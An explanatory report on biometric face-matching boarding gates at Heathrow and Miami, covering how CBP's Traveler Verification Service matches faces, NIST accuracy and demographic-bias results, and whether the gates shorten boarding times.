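# Biometric Boarding Gates at Airports: What Replacing Attendants Does to Privacy and to the Noticing of Suspicious Behaviour

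## What happens at a boarding gate, and where biometric gates came in

A biometric gate is a camera or fingerprint reader at an airport boarding gate that confirms who a passenger is by matching a feature of the body, nearly always the face. Some have doors that open when the match succeeds, and others are just a camera on a stand next to the airline's desk. An attendant, the airline or airport employee who checks passengers onto the aircraft, otherwise makes this check by comparing the passenger with the passport photograph. Airlines and airports began trying biometric gates in the 2010s, and in the United States the gates have spread largely through a government programme that records which foreign nationals leave the country.

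### What the attendant does

Comparing a passenger's face with their passport is one of several jobs the attendant does, most of them in the few seconds the passenger spends at the desk.

- The attendant scans the boarding pass, which shows whether the passenger has a seat on this flight and not on the one leaving from the next gate.
- On international flights the attendant opens the passport and compares the photograph with the face, and the name with the name on the boarding pass. On US domestic flights attendants usually skip this.
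- Each scan updates the airline's departure control system, the software that holds every passenger's seat and boarding status. From it the attendant reconciles the people who have boarded with the manifest, the list of people who have a booking, and sees who is missing.
- The attendant handles refusals and errors: a passport number that someone mistyped, a wrong date of birth, a missing visa, a passenger who is in no state to fly.
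- While doing all this, the attendant sees each person at arm's length, often hears them speak, and can notice who they are travelling with. This is a by-product of the other tasks more than a task of its own.

US regulations require airlines to ensure that whoever presents a travel document "is the person to whom the travel document was issued", as restated in *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025) by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency. CBP does not permanently station officers at departure gates, partly because US airports were not designed with a secure area for inspecting departing passengers. It relies on passenger details that airlines send in advance, and sends a team to a gate when something in those details warrants it. On an ordinary US departure, the gate attendant is therefore the last person to compare the passport with the passenger's face.

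### Two other checkpoints that use the same cameras

Airports now match faces at several points, and news reports often confuse them. At the security checkpoint, staff look for weapons and other banned items, and in the US an officer checks identity first. Miami's airport and CLEAR, a company that sells members a faster identity check, opened biometric gates at two of these checkpoints ahead of the 2026 World Cup. According to Future Travel Experience's *Miami International Airport opens CLEAR biometric eGates ahead of FIFA World Cup* (2026), members skip the officer's podium but still go through full security screening.

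Border eGates are automated passport barriers that governments run, usually at arrival, to decide who may enter the country. Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK’s new contactless e-gates* (2026) dates Britain's switch to contactless gates to early 2027, and Lawrence's *UK airports are swapping passports for contactless ‘face scanners’* (2026) lists Heathrow among the airports due to get them. Border eGates play no part in boarding an aircraft, but even the trade press has confused them with boarding gates. Biometric Update's *British Airways introduces facial recognition border control gates at Heathrow airport* was about boarding gates that the airline installed in 2017 for domestic flights, which cross no border.

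### How a camera can know a passenger

A biometric is a bodily feature, such as a face, fingerprint or iris, that differs enough from person to person to tell people apart. To compare two photographs of a face, software computes a template from each one, a string of numbers that describes the face, and measures how similar the two templates are.

The comparison can take two forms. In one-to-one matching, the passenger claims an identity, for example by presenting a passport, and the software compares the live face with that single record. In one-to-many matching, the passenger claims no identity, and the software identifies them by searching for the live face in a gallery, which is a set of stored templates.

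American departure gates mostly work by one-to-many matching, using CBP's cloud-based Traveler Verification Service (TVS). The contract file of Miami-Dade County, which owns Miami's airport, describes the sequence. The airline collects passengers' details at check-in. CBP uses them to pull photographs it already holds, from passport and visa applications and earlier border crossings, into a gallery for that flight. It publishes the gallery six hours before departure and refreshes the data every ten minutes as passengers check in and attendants correct mistakes. At the gate, a camera photographs the passenger and sends the image to TVS. A green light means a match, and a red light means the airline must board the passenger by hand and look at the documents.

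Because the gallery covers one flight, the system compares each face with those of a few hundred people at most, rather than everyone in the government's files. CBP reports match rates above 98 percent, but that figure needs some explanation.

### Heathrow

Heathrow has been testing biometric systems for much longer than it has used them in regular service. After abandoning a plan to fingerprint passengers at Terminal 5, the airport ran a two-month trial in 2013 that invited South African Airways passengers at Terminal 1 to board using a face scan. Biometric Update's *Heathrow trials biometric self-boarding* describes a barrier that took an infrared scan of the passenger's face, compared it with a scan from check-in, and opened if the two matched. The airport said the benefit was that airline staff would need to check a passenger's identity only once during the departure process.

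In 2017 British Airways introduced the version that lasted, at Terminal 5 and for domestic flights only. A camera at security records the passenger's face along with the boarding pass, and a second camera at the gate checks that the face and pass match that record. The airline started with three gates and planned another 33. International Airport Review's *British Airways introduces new automated biometric technology* reported that three more would be added each week until mid-June. Early reports based on a staff memo overstated the change by saying that passengers could board without any documents. Five years later, Passenger Self Service noted that domestic passengers still had to scan a boarding pass to open the barrier.

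The gate establishes only that the person boarding is the person who came through security with that boarding pass. It does not check a passport, so it does not confirm that the name on the pass is theirs.

In 2018 Heathrow announced a much bigger next step, a £50 million programme that would let passengers who opted in go from check-in to aircraft without showing a passport or boarding pass. Heathrow expected to start it in the summer of 2019. Biometric Update's *Heathrow curb-to-gate biometrics said to be world's biggest single deployment* quotes a spokesperson as saying the system would only match a passenger's image to the one on their passport chip, which is one-to-one matching. British Airways meanwhile installed self-service gates for international flights at Terminal 5, but these scanned boarding cards, not faces. Travel Weekly's *BA moves towards biometric boarding on international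 flights at Heathrow* presented them as a first step. By then, more than three million of the airline's domestic passengers had already boarded using facial recognition.

The large programme cannot have gone to plan, because face boarding on international flights from Heathrow was still being trialled in November 2022. Head for Points' *British Airways trialling biometric check-in for international flights* (2022) called British Airways the first UK airline to attempt such a trial. It covered one route, to Malaga, for six months. The airline emailed selected passengers three days before their flight, and those who accepted registered their face, passport and boarding pass on a phone or tablet at home. Cameras in the terminal then compared their faces with that record. They still had to carry their passports, which they would need to enter Spain. The trial was small, as the route had six flights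 a week and Passenger Self Service guessed that about 45 people would take part on each.

In October 2023, British Airways' chief information officer said in a release from IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, that the airline had introduced biometric boarding "on selected flights" earlier that year. He did not say which flights or how many. The same release announced a demonstration journey from Heathrow to Rome, in which biometric gates let one traveller through security, into lounges and onto the aircraft.

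The most informative document for 2026 is *Look out digital identity is here to stay*, a slide presentation by Thomas, a manager at IAG, the group that owns British Airways. The presentation lists another proof of concept for March 2026, from Heathrow to Hong Kong. The group's roadmap places "biometric enabled journeys" at 2028 and seamless travel, which would also need commitment from airports and governments, at 2030. This timeline would be unlikely if British Airways already boarded most of its international passengers at Heathrow by face. Biometric boarding at Heathrow in 2026 therefore seems to be established on British Airways' domestic flights and still partial or experimental on international ones.

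### Miami

In February 2018 Miami's airport opened a hall where face matching screened all international arrivals. Boarding followed in 2019 with a Lufthansa flight to Munich, which Biometric Update's *MIA partners with CBP and SITA for facial recognition departures* describes as the airport's first use of biometric exit. Air France, Virgin Atlantic and United also took part in the trials.

On 3 May 2022 the county commissioners approved a seven-year, $9,143,650 contract with SITA, which supplies IT to airports and airlines. The contract covers every domestic and international gate. Two weeks later the airport announced biometric boarding at more than 130 gates, the largest installation of its kind at any US airport.

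The completion date then moved from 2023 to 2024. Passenger Terminal Today's *Largest US rollout of biometric boarding technology approved for Miami airport* gave 2023 when the county approved the contract, and Miami International Airport's *MIA wins global award for passenger experience innovation* (2022) gave the same year that September. The version of the airport's *Biometric boarding landing soon at MIA* (2022) now online is dated May but gives 2024, most likely because the airport later edited it. The rollout began in October 2022 with two gates handling 20 flights a week.

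The airport has not announced how many of its 130-plus gates board people by face in 2026. A trade feature, Airport Improvement's *Miami Int'l Redefines Int'l Arrivals Process* (2026), describes a large biometric installation there, but that system is for arrivals. It consists of 13 camera pods at passport control for US citizens coming home, in service since November 2025. The pods run on the same SITA product as the boarding gates, so news about the two is easy to confuse.

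The county bought "more than 130 biometric gates", but the number that match faces on a given day must be smaller, because the contract lets each gate run in any of three modes. In the full biometric mode, the face replaces the boarding pass. In the hybrid mode, for airlines whose software cannot accept a face match in place of a barcode, the passenger scans the pass and then looks at the camera. In the third mode, used for airlines that decline to use TVS and for all domestic flights unless the county pays to extend the system, the gate only reads barcodes. The choice lies with each airline and its software supplier. American Airlines, the only carrier at Miami with its own gate system, had to modify that system before its gates could join, and the contract made the completion date depend on this work.

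### How common biometric boarding is in late 2026

In July 2022, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was using face recognition on departing passengers at 32 airports, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), a testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency. By September 2025, the share of departing air travellers whose identity CBP had "biometrically confirmed" had reached 52 percent, according to a New York Times figure cited in One Mile at a Time's *United States Secretly Expands Exit Controls For International Air Travelers*. The post says it is unclear whether the figure covers only international travellers, but that is the most natural reading, since the programme concerns people leaving the country.

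Not all of that 52 percent went through a biometric gate. Biometric Update's *CBP biometric exit blurs lines between convenience and surveillance* describes a hybrid programme, in which airline cameras photograph passengers at some gates and federal officers use handheld devices where an airline or airport has no equipment. Officers have photographed some passengers in the jet bridge with what looked like ordinary phones. Attendants still checked those passengers at the gate, and the officers added a second check afterwards.

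A US federal rule in force since 26 December 2025 removed the limit of 15 airports and seaports for biometric exit pilots and lets the government photograph any departing foreign national, though US citizens may decline. CBP expects to cover all commercial airports, for both entry and exit, within three to five years. In July 2026 EB-5 Insights, a law firm's immigration blog, reported that the technology was in use at "a substantial percentage" of international departure gates, which is vague but consistent with the 52 percent figure. Britain has no comparable national figure. Airlines and airports there have introduced the gates one project at a time, without a government exit programme to drive adoption.

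The gates in use today change attendants' work but do not eliminate it. Someone has to deal with red lights, and CBP expects an attendant to check the passports of citizens who decline the camera by hand. Miami's contract requires a clear path around the barriers for these passengers, for wheelchairs and for strollers. It also provides for a screen from which attendants can switch a gate back to barcodes if TVS goes down. British Airways said of the Malaga trial, in a statement carried by AviTrader, that the technology "frees our people up to look after more complex customer inquiries". Thomas's slides also include an "exception alert for gate team", which implies that staff remain at the gate.

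Biometric gates do remove the attendant's routine look at each passenger. When the light is green, no attendant needs to compare a face with a passport, so the passengers who get a close look are those the system could not match or who asked for a person. It is harder to establish whether airlines also roster fewer attendants per flight, because British Airways and Miami describe attendants' duties but not their numbers. Thomas lists "operating cost efficiencies" among the aims for 2030, and reducing staff time at the gate is an obvious way to achieve them.

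## How a gate matches a face or a fingerprint

Every biometric gate compares the passenger's face with a reference photograph taken earlier. The meaning of a green light depends on where that photograph came from and how closely the operator requires the two to match. US departure gates are the best-documented case.

### From passenger list to green light

CBP first builds a gallery of photographs for each flight from the airline's manifest. Besides passport, visa and border photographs, the gallery can include pictures from immigration applications and other encounters with the government, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025). A frequent visitor can have dozens of photographs on file.

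Some booked passengers never get into the gallery. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons. A first-time visitor may have no earlier photograph. The airline may have sent a misspelt name, or a name the passenger used before marriage. The photograph may be so poor that the software cannot find a face in it. These passengers will get a red light however good the matching is.

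TVS then computes a template, a set of numbers, from each photograph. The software finds the face, straightens it and runs it through a neural network that developers have trained to produce similar numbers for two photographs of the same person. In *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, Liguori (2026) reports from a talk by NIST's Patrick Grother that it is possible to work back from the template towards the face.

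The camera at the gate must photograph the passenger before any matching begins, and this step can fail. A member of the NIST team watched boarding at five airports in June 2019. Some cameras took no photo, and others took one only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. Children stood on tiptoe to reach a camera mounted more than five feet up, which sometimes worked.

If the camera gets a usable picture, TVS computes a template from it and compares this with each template in the gallery, producing a similarity score each time. If the highest score is above the threshold, TVS returns the identity attached to that template, which may be wrong. *Measurement of Performance in Biometric Exit* (Grother, 2020) put the whole exchange with the cloud at about one second and noted that the matching algorithm came from the Japanese company NEC.

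Face recognition algorithms do not score similarity on a common scale. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from Idemia gave a score of 6,803.72 and one from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same photographs. The operator has to choose a threshold for each algorithm. This is a policy choice, because a lower threshold rejects fewer rightful passengers but lets more strangers through.

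When no score passes the threshold, the passenger can try the camera again or go to the attendant for a manual check. At some gates in 2019, staff sent people straight to the manual check. According to the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's outbound officers also get an immediate notification on a mobile device and can come to the gate to inspect the passenger.

### Where the reference photograph comes from

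TVS does not use the passenger's physical passport, but Heathrow planned a larger system that relied on it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, advised the airport on the plan in 2019 and 2020, mainly on consent, and the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) describes the design. A camera at the bag drop photographs the passenger, and software compares this photograph with the one on the passport's chip. If they match, the system keeps a template of the new photograph. A second camera photographs the passenger at the boarding gate, and the software compares that photograph with the template.

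This design should make the comparison at the gate easy, because the two photographs are taken only hours apart. The harder comparison, with a passport photograph that may be almost ten years old, takes place at the bag drop, where staff have more time to sort out a failure. For flights to the United States, Heathrow also considered sending the bag-drop photograph to TVS, which would compare it with photographs from earlier US visits. If TVS found no match, a machine or a member of staff would have checked the passenger's passport.

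The ICO report also contains the likely reason British Airways' domestic gates rely only on a photograph taken at security. In a lounge that domestic and international passengers share, someone changing planes between two foreign countries could swap boarding passes with a domestic passenger, fly to another British city and leave the airport without passing border control. A 2009 amendment to the Immigration Act 1971 requires Heathrow to prevent this with a biometric system. A photograph taken at security is enough because the gate can use it to detect any later swap.

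| Design | Reference photograph | What the gate compares | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US departure gates (TVS) | Government files | Live face against one flight's gallery | The person resembles someone booked on this flight, as the government knows them |
| Heathrow plan studied by the ICO | Passport chip, then a new photograph at bag drop | Live face against the bag-drop template | The person is the one whose passport the system checked earlier that day |
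| Heathrow domestic gates | Photograph taken at security | Live face and boarding pass against the security record | The person came through security with this boarding pass |

### Why departure gates use faces and not fingerprints

A fingerprint gate works much the same way. The passenger presses one or more fingers on a reader, and software computes a template from the ridges and compares it with a stored one. The main difference is that somebody must have taken the passenger's fingerprints beforehand.

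The US has taken fingerprints from many foreign visitors on arrival since 2004, and still does at first encounters. For departure, the Department of Homeland Security chose faces, mostly for practical reasons. Every international traveller has already given some government a photograph, so CBP rarely needs to collect anything new. Passengers know how to stand in front of a camera, and an airline can put one at an existing gate without rebuilding it. Photographing everyone also avoids the difficulty of fingerprinting the very young and the old, and lets the airline run one queue. The old regulations exempted people under 14 and over 79, partly because readers of the time could not take good prints from them. Small children's ridges are too fine for typical sensors, and old skin is less elastic, so it is hard to press flat.

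The department was defending a programme it had already built, but its reasons are plausible, and accuracy probably did not count against fingerprints. NIST restarted its large fingerprint-search tests after a 13-year break, and Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reported that an early entry, from Tech5, missed one search in a thousand. Biometric Update's *0% false negative for Dermalog in NIST FRIF identification flats evaluation* reported that the German company Dermalog missed none when it searched with flat impressions of all the fingers, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent or less. Fingerprints also have a security advantage, because, as Grother points out, anyone can find a stranger's face on social media or photograph it in the street, whereas a usable copy of a fingerprint is hard to get.

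### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a rightful passenger whom the system fails to match. Grother and colleagues define the false negative identification rate (FNIR) as follows:

FNIR = searches in which the top candidate is the wrong person or scores below the threshold ÷ all searches by people in the gallery

A false positive is a person whom the system matches to somebody else's record. The standard measure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which covers only people who should not match anybody:

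FPIR = searches by people outside the gallery that return a match ÷ all searches by people outside the gallery

A higher threshold lowers the FPIR and raises the FNIR.

The size of the gallery also matters, because someone who is not on the flight can get through by resembling any one of the passengers. Let FMR, the false match rate, be the chance that one comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. The chance that a stranger fails to match one stored person is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of failing to match all N people in the gallery is (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of matching at least one is therefore:

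FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the FMR is very small, the FPIR is close to N × FMR. To let through only 1 stranger in 3,333 with a gallery of 420, the software can make at most about one false match in 1.4 million comparisons. With a gallery of 42,000, roughly what an airport-wide checkpoint might need, the limit falls to one in 140 million. CBP therefore gains a good deal by searching one flight at a time. A gate that checks a single claimed identity gains more, because N is 1 and the FPIR equals the FMR.

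The formula describes software that compares the live face with each stored template in turn and then sorts the scores. Some algorithms instead adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, which keeps the FPIR roughly constant. NEC's algorithms did this in NIST's tests, so the formula may not describe the American gates very well.

### NIST's boarding simulation of 2021

The most relevant public test of boarding by face is now more than five years old. Grother and colleagues used 825,976 photographs that border officers took of arriving passengers and 132,931 taken at departure in 2018 and early 2019 (their methods section gives 127,258 for the departure set). The Department of Homeland Security supplied all of them. From the arrival photographs, they built galleries for 567 simulated flights of 420 people, a reasonable load for a large twin-aisle jet. Everyone on a flight held travel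 documents from the same region of the world. This made the test harder, because people from the same region tend to look more alike, but it was also fairly realistic, since a flight to Japan carries many Japanese people.

NIST then ran 29 algorithms, which developers had submitted between mid-2018 and April 2021. Each algorithm searched every gallery for every departure photograph. At most 420 people in the search set belonged on any one flight, and the rest served as strangers. That gave around 72 million stranger searches per algorithm, and NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 1 in 3,333 of those searches produced a false match. The false negative rates at those thresholds varied widely, and the table shows them for five of the algorithms.

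| Algorithm and date | Gallery of 420, one photo each | Gallery of 420, about six photos each | Gallery of 42,000, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010, February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 0.61% |
| Idemia-008, March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.49% |
| Microsoft-006, October 2018 | 0.71% | 0.23% | 3.21% |
| NEC-003, October 2018 | 1.29% | 0.99% | 1.78% |
| NEC-000, June 2018 | 18.85% | 15.41% | 91.97% |

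At a miss rate of 0.13 percent, about one passenger is sent to the attendant for every two flights of 420 people. At 1.29 percent, about five are sent per flight. The worst algorithm would have sent 79. VisionLabs-010 boarded 428 of the 567 flights without a miss using one stored photograph per person, and 545 using several. NEC-003 did so for 66 flights with one photograph and 111 with several.

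Storing several photographs of a passenger helps because one is more likely to show how they look now. In NIST's test, this cut the misses of the best algorithms by more than a factor of six, but those of NEC-003 by only about a quarter. NIST suggests that it may have held NEC-003 back by entering each photograph as a separate template, which kept the software from combining them. The benefit goes mainly to foreign travellers, because TVS does not add recent border photographs of US citizens to its gallery. A citizen may therefore have only one picture there, though it will usually be a passport portrait, which is better than the arrival-hall snapshots in the test.

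The false positive rate of 1 in 3,333 in NIST's report applies to people who are not on the flight, such as someone who has come to the wrong gate. If one such person tried to board every flight, the system would accept one of them in about 3,333 flights. The report divides 3,333 by the 420 people at the gate and states that the rate implies one mismatch about every eight flights. That would be right if none of the 420 had a photograph in the gallery, but nearly all of them do, and their own photographs will usually outscore everybody else's.

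The system can still match one booked passenger to another and record the wrong person as boarded. The other passenger may later get a red light, or appear to have boarded twice. The 1 in 3,333 figure does not cover this error, and in 2021 the testing standards did not define a rate for it. The NIST observer saw it happen in 2019, and also saw cameras pick up airline staff standing near the gate and match them to passengers.

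Grother and colleagues say their results do not measure how well TVS works. NIST tested prototypes rather than the deployed software, and the study did not focus on cameras, which Grother called "an influential variable" in NIST's announcement. Several features of the test probably made errors look more common than they are at real gates. For example, the arrival photographs were often badly lit, and airlines have improved their cameras since 2019. Other features had the opposite effect. Airlines sometimes steered very tall or short passengers and families with children away from the cameras, so the photographs may leave out some of the hardest cases. A simulation with existing photographs also cannot count the people whom the cameras failed to photograph.

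### CBP's 98 percent

The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 rule cites the figure "greater than 98 percent" twice, from two different sources. The first is NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects, which tested algorithms on stored photographs and did not measure boarding gates. The other is CBP's internal analysis of "international traveler screening operations", a phrase that seems to cover arrivals as well as departures.

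The department does not define the denominator in either passage, and the choice could change the figure a lot. A rate per search leaves out everyone the camera never photographed. A rate per booked passenger would include them, along with people who had no photograph on file and people the airline let through on paper documents. A rate per traveller might count someone who matched on the third attempt as a success. If the figure means that up to 2 percent of people who look at the camera fail to match, up to eight passengers on a flight of 420 would have to go to the attendant. This is somewhat worse than NEC-003 in the simulation and far worse than the leading algorithms of 2021.

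A 2007 US law set a target of verifying 97 percent of travellers' exits, and almost all the algorithms in NIST's simulation met that target in flight-sized galleries.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

NIST has since renamed its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers seem to have submitted more algorithms to the boarding test since the July 2021 report. Paravision, an American developer, advertises match rates of 99.91 percent with one stored photograph and 99.98 percent with one or more. Its best algorithm in that report reached 99.59 and 99.93 percent.

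Most recent results come from a different test, in which software searches much larger galleries. ROC, another developer, says the traveller and border searches run against 1.6 million people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives the permitted false positive rate as 0.3 percent, which is looser than the 0.03 percent in the boarding simulation. But if the formula for gallery size holds, the limit on each comparison is about 380 times stricter than for a flight of 420. An algorithm that does well in this test should handle a boarding gallery easily, provided that the photographs are of similar quality.

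The leading algorithms are very accurate. Biometric Update reported in early 2025 that NEC's latest algorithm missed 0.07 percent of searches in a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. NEC's 2018 software had trailed in the boarding simulation, but by then the company was at or near the top. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the same series of tests. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports the company's statement that its errors in matching border photographs to visa portraits had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. Klare (2025), who works for ROC, found in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* that the top ten algorithms had hardly improved on mugshots in three years, while their errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5.

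An airport that buys an average algorithm gets much less accurate matching. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that an algorithm from Iris ID ranked just above the middle of more than 350 in NIST's one-to-one test. At a false match rate of one in a million, it failed to match 1.08 percent of pairs of border photographs of the same person. A flight of 420 needs a false match rate close to that, so four or five of its passengers would wrongly get a red light.

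In June 2026 Grother listed conditions under which a face search will succeed "100% of the time". The operator must use a recent leading algorithm, and the database must contain a photograph of the person that is not too old. The new image must be unmanipulated and have only limited quality problems. The remaining errors come from very poor photographs, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Identical twins are still hard to tell apart, and they often travel together.

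For a gallery of a few hundred faces, most of these conditions can be met. The red lights attendants still see in late 2026 are therefore more likely to come from missing reference photographs, awkward cameras and old software than from the limits of face matching. This is an inference from tests of algorithms, because there are no recent public measurements from the gates themselves.

### Whom the errors fall on

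False negative and false positive rates both vary between groups of passengers, but for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives mainly to poor photography. A badly set camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. False positive rates vary even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm can give consistently higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group. This may happen because the developer's training images included too few people from that group.

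In the 2021 simulation, many algorithms failed to match women somewhat more often than men, often by about one extra passenger per flight. Grother and colleagues did not know why. Error rates differed little between regions of the world. Better algorithms nearly removed these gaps, because an algorithm that misses only one passenger in every two flights can't miss many more people from one group than from another. A second look at the camera narrows the gaps further.

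Greater accuracy did much less to even out false positive rates between groups. Every algorithm had a higher rate for women than for men, typically two or three times as high. Asian women commonly had ten times the rate of European men, and with one Canon algorithm the rates varied by a factor of 30. In a 2020 run of the simulation, Grother found the tenfold gap in VisionLabs-009, which missed the fewest passengers. NEC-003 missed many more passengers, but its false positive rates were much more even, mostly between 2 and 7 in 10,000, because NEC had worked on evening them out. An airport that picks its software only by match rate could therefore end up with a larger gap between groups.

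Age adds to the effect, and many algorithms can produce 100 times more false positives for elderly women from certain countries. The gaps were still there in June 2026, when Grother showed results for men aged 20 to 35 from one algorithm that used a single threshold worldwide. Pairs of men from Poland falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs from Ghana about once in 1,550.

Such gaps can grow at boarding because, according to NIST, they widen when both the gallery and the people compared against it include the affected group, as on a flight to Accra or Hanoi. In the worst case it simulated, Asian women with a Canon algorithm, NIST estimated between one and two false matches per flight. That estimate again assumes that no passenger is in the gallery, so the true number is probably well below it.

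When a gate matches a passenger to someone else, or fails to match her at all, she usually has to wait while the attendant sorts out who has boarded. If she is a foreign visitor, the government may also have no biometric record that she left, and she could later face questions about overstaying her visa.

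## Whether biometric gates make boarding faster

Airlines that tried biometric gates reported boarding passengers in about half the usual time. CBP did its own timing in 2021 and found that boarding took slightly longer. Both can be true, because a quicker check at the gate shortens boarding only if the gate is holding passengers up, and on many flights the aircraft aisle is slower.

### The airlines' figures

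In a 2019 slide presentation about its face-matching service, CBP quoted boarding times from Lufthansa, British Airways and JetBlue. Business Traveller's *British Airways continues biometric US trials* (2018) includes a fourth, which British Airways gave for its flights from Orlando to Gatwick. The table converts all four into seconds per passenger.

| Flight | Passengers | Boarding time | Seconds per passenger | Lanes open |
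|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa, Airbus A380 | 350 | 20 minutes | 3.4 | Not stated |
| British Airways, Los Angeles | More than 400 | 22 minutes | 3.3 or less | Not stated |
| British Airways, Orlando | Almost 240 | About 10 minutes | 2.5 | 2 |
| JetBlue | 93 | 10 minutes | 6.5 | Not stated |

CBP gave JetBlue's average as 5.5 seconds per passenger, which doesn't match the other numbers on the slide. At that pace, 93 passengers would have boarded in eight and a half minutes. The 5.5-second figure may count only the time people spent at the camera, without the gaps between them.

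Only the Orlando figure comes with a number of lanes. Globetrender (2018) reported that British Airways used two biometric gates there, so each gate let a passenger through about every five seconds. If gates elsewhere worked at a similar pace, Lufthansa must have used at least two lanes to board 350 people in 20 minutes, and British Airways must also have used at least two in Los Angeles. JetBlue could have used one. Los Angeles World Airports' *Passengers Use Their Own Faces as Boarding Passes in Biometric "E-Gate" Demonstration* (2018) names the three boarding gates that had the equipment, but does not give the number of lanes each flight used.

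The comparisons with ordinary boarding are also weak. British Airways said 22 minutes was less than half the time it needed without the technology, which implies about 45 minutes. The Department of Homeland Security used a 45-minute baseline for the A380 in its 2020 proposal for the biometric exit rule, but that baseline came from a different airline than the one that boarded 350 people in 20 minutes. For Orlando, the department relied on a news article that put the usual time at 30 minutes and the saving at 15, which implies boarding took 15 minutes, not the ten British Airways reported. It is also unclear how many attendants worked at these gates before the trials.

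The department did not think these results would carry over to other flights. They came from some of the largest passenger aircraft, at places that CBP and its partners had chosen partly because the system was easy to introduce there. The department attributed much of the time saved to boarding through several doors, which an airline can do without a camera.

### Why a faster gate may not shorten boarding

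Passengers pass two possible bottlenecks in a row. At the gate, someone or something checks them. In the aircraft, each passenger stops to lift a bag and blocks the people behind. The slower of the two sets the pace:

Boarding time ≈ N × (the larger of g ÷ L and a)

Here N is the number of passengers, g is the number of seconds each passenger occupies a lane, L is the number of lanes, and a is the number of seconds the aircraft needs to take in each passenger.

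Suppose an attendant takes eight seconds to scan a boarding pass and check a passport, and a biometric gate takes five, as at Orlando. A single-aisle aircraft boarding through one door might take in a passenger every six seconds, which is close to JetBlue's pace. A very large aircraft boarding through several doors might take in one every two seconds. All of these figures except the five seconds are assumptions.

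| Set-up at the gate | 180 passengers, one door | 400 passengers, several doors |
|---|---|---|
| Two attendants | 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Two biometric gates | 18 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Four attendants | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |

On the smaller flight, two attendants could clear the queue in 12 minutes and two biometric gates in seven and a half. Boarding takes 18 minutes either way, because passengers who get through the gate sooner wait in the jet bridge. On the larger flight, the gate is the bottleneck and the cameras save ten minutes, but opening two more desks would save even more. An airline that introduces cameras and adds lanes or doors at the same time therefore can't tell how much the cameras contributed.

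This would explain why JetBlue, which flies only single-aisle aircraft, boarded passengers at about half the rate of the other two airlines. According to CBP's slides, JetBlue found that biometric boarding "meters" passengers better, which presumably means it spaces them more evenly. That might make the jet bridge less crowded, but it does not shorten boarding.

Boarding speed also depends on how the airline sets up the gate. In Los Angeles, British Airways identified passengers by face alone, without a boarding pass, so the camera replaced other steps. In Miami's hybrid mode, the gate takes a photograph in addition to scanning the boarding pass. This can still save time on an international flight if the attendant no longer has to open each passport.

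### What CBP measured

CBP's first timing study, in 2017, tested an arrangement that added a step to boarding. CBP officers stood at an extra station in the queue, where they scanned each boarding pass and took a photograph, and an airline employee then scanned the pass again. The extra step took nine seconds per traveller, not counting manual checks of people who failed to match. According to the Department of Homeland Security, it did not lengthen boarding overall, because passengers were already standing in line, which means that the extra station was not the bottleneck.

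The department expected much better results once airlines merged the photograph with boarding. In its 2020 proposal, it assumed that every traveller would save five minutes, a cautious third of the 15 minutes that airlines had reported saving. It valued travellers' time at $47.10 an hour, which brought the total to between $1.29 billion and $1.48 billion over five years, depending on the discount rate. The forecast for 2024 alone was $565 million.

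Even without the problem of doors and lanes, this calculation overestimated the time saved. When boarding gets five minutes shorter, the last passenger in the queue saves five minutes and the first saves almost nothing. Unless the aircraft also leaves earlier, passengers spend the time they save in their seats instead of in the queue.

CBP timed biometric boarding between 22 August and 1 September 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security used the results in its final rule of October 2025. Taking and matching the photograph took 3.42 seconds on average. The department estimated that biometric boarding added "less than 4-6 seconds" to each traveller's boarding, at a cost of less than 12 cents per person. It concluded that airlines needed extra staff hours because flights took longer to board. It counted no cost savings at departure, and listed shorter aircraft turnarounds only as a possible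 benefit once the programme is complete.

An extra four to six seconds per passenger adds 12 to 18 minutes when 180 people board through a single lane, but the effect on a flight can be much smaller. In the worked example, if two attendants take 12 seconds per passenger instead of eight, they still keep up with the single-aisle aircraft, and boarding still takes 18 minutes. If they take 14 seconds, boarding takes 21 minutes.

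The department's main caveat is that pandemic rules were in force during the study. These may have slowed both ordinary and biometric boarding, so their effect on the difference between the two is unclear. The department also mentions that attendants and passengers have had years to get used to the cameras, which is a better reason to expect improvement. It thinks the time added by biometric boarding could by now have shrunk or turned into a saving.

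That may well be right, but the department relied on an 11-day study from 2021 when it issued the rule more than four years later. Neither CBP nor anyone independent seems to have published a newer measurement of boarding times. Later claims about speed mostly concern the camera check. According to EB-5 Insights, the process usually takes a few seconds, which is consistent with CBP's figure of 3.42 seconds.

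The Heathrow trial of November 2022 is also inconclusive. Southan (2022), in *British Airways trials 'passport-free' biometric travel*, reported that the cameras verified passengers in under three seconds. A British Airways manager predicted that this "will reduce the time it takes us to board aircraft". The volunteers got priority boarding and a fast lane at security, so their journeys would have been quicker than other passengers' even without a camera.

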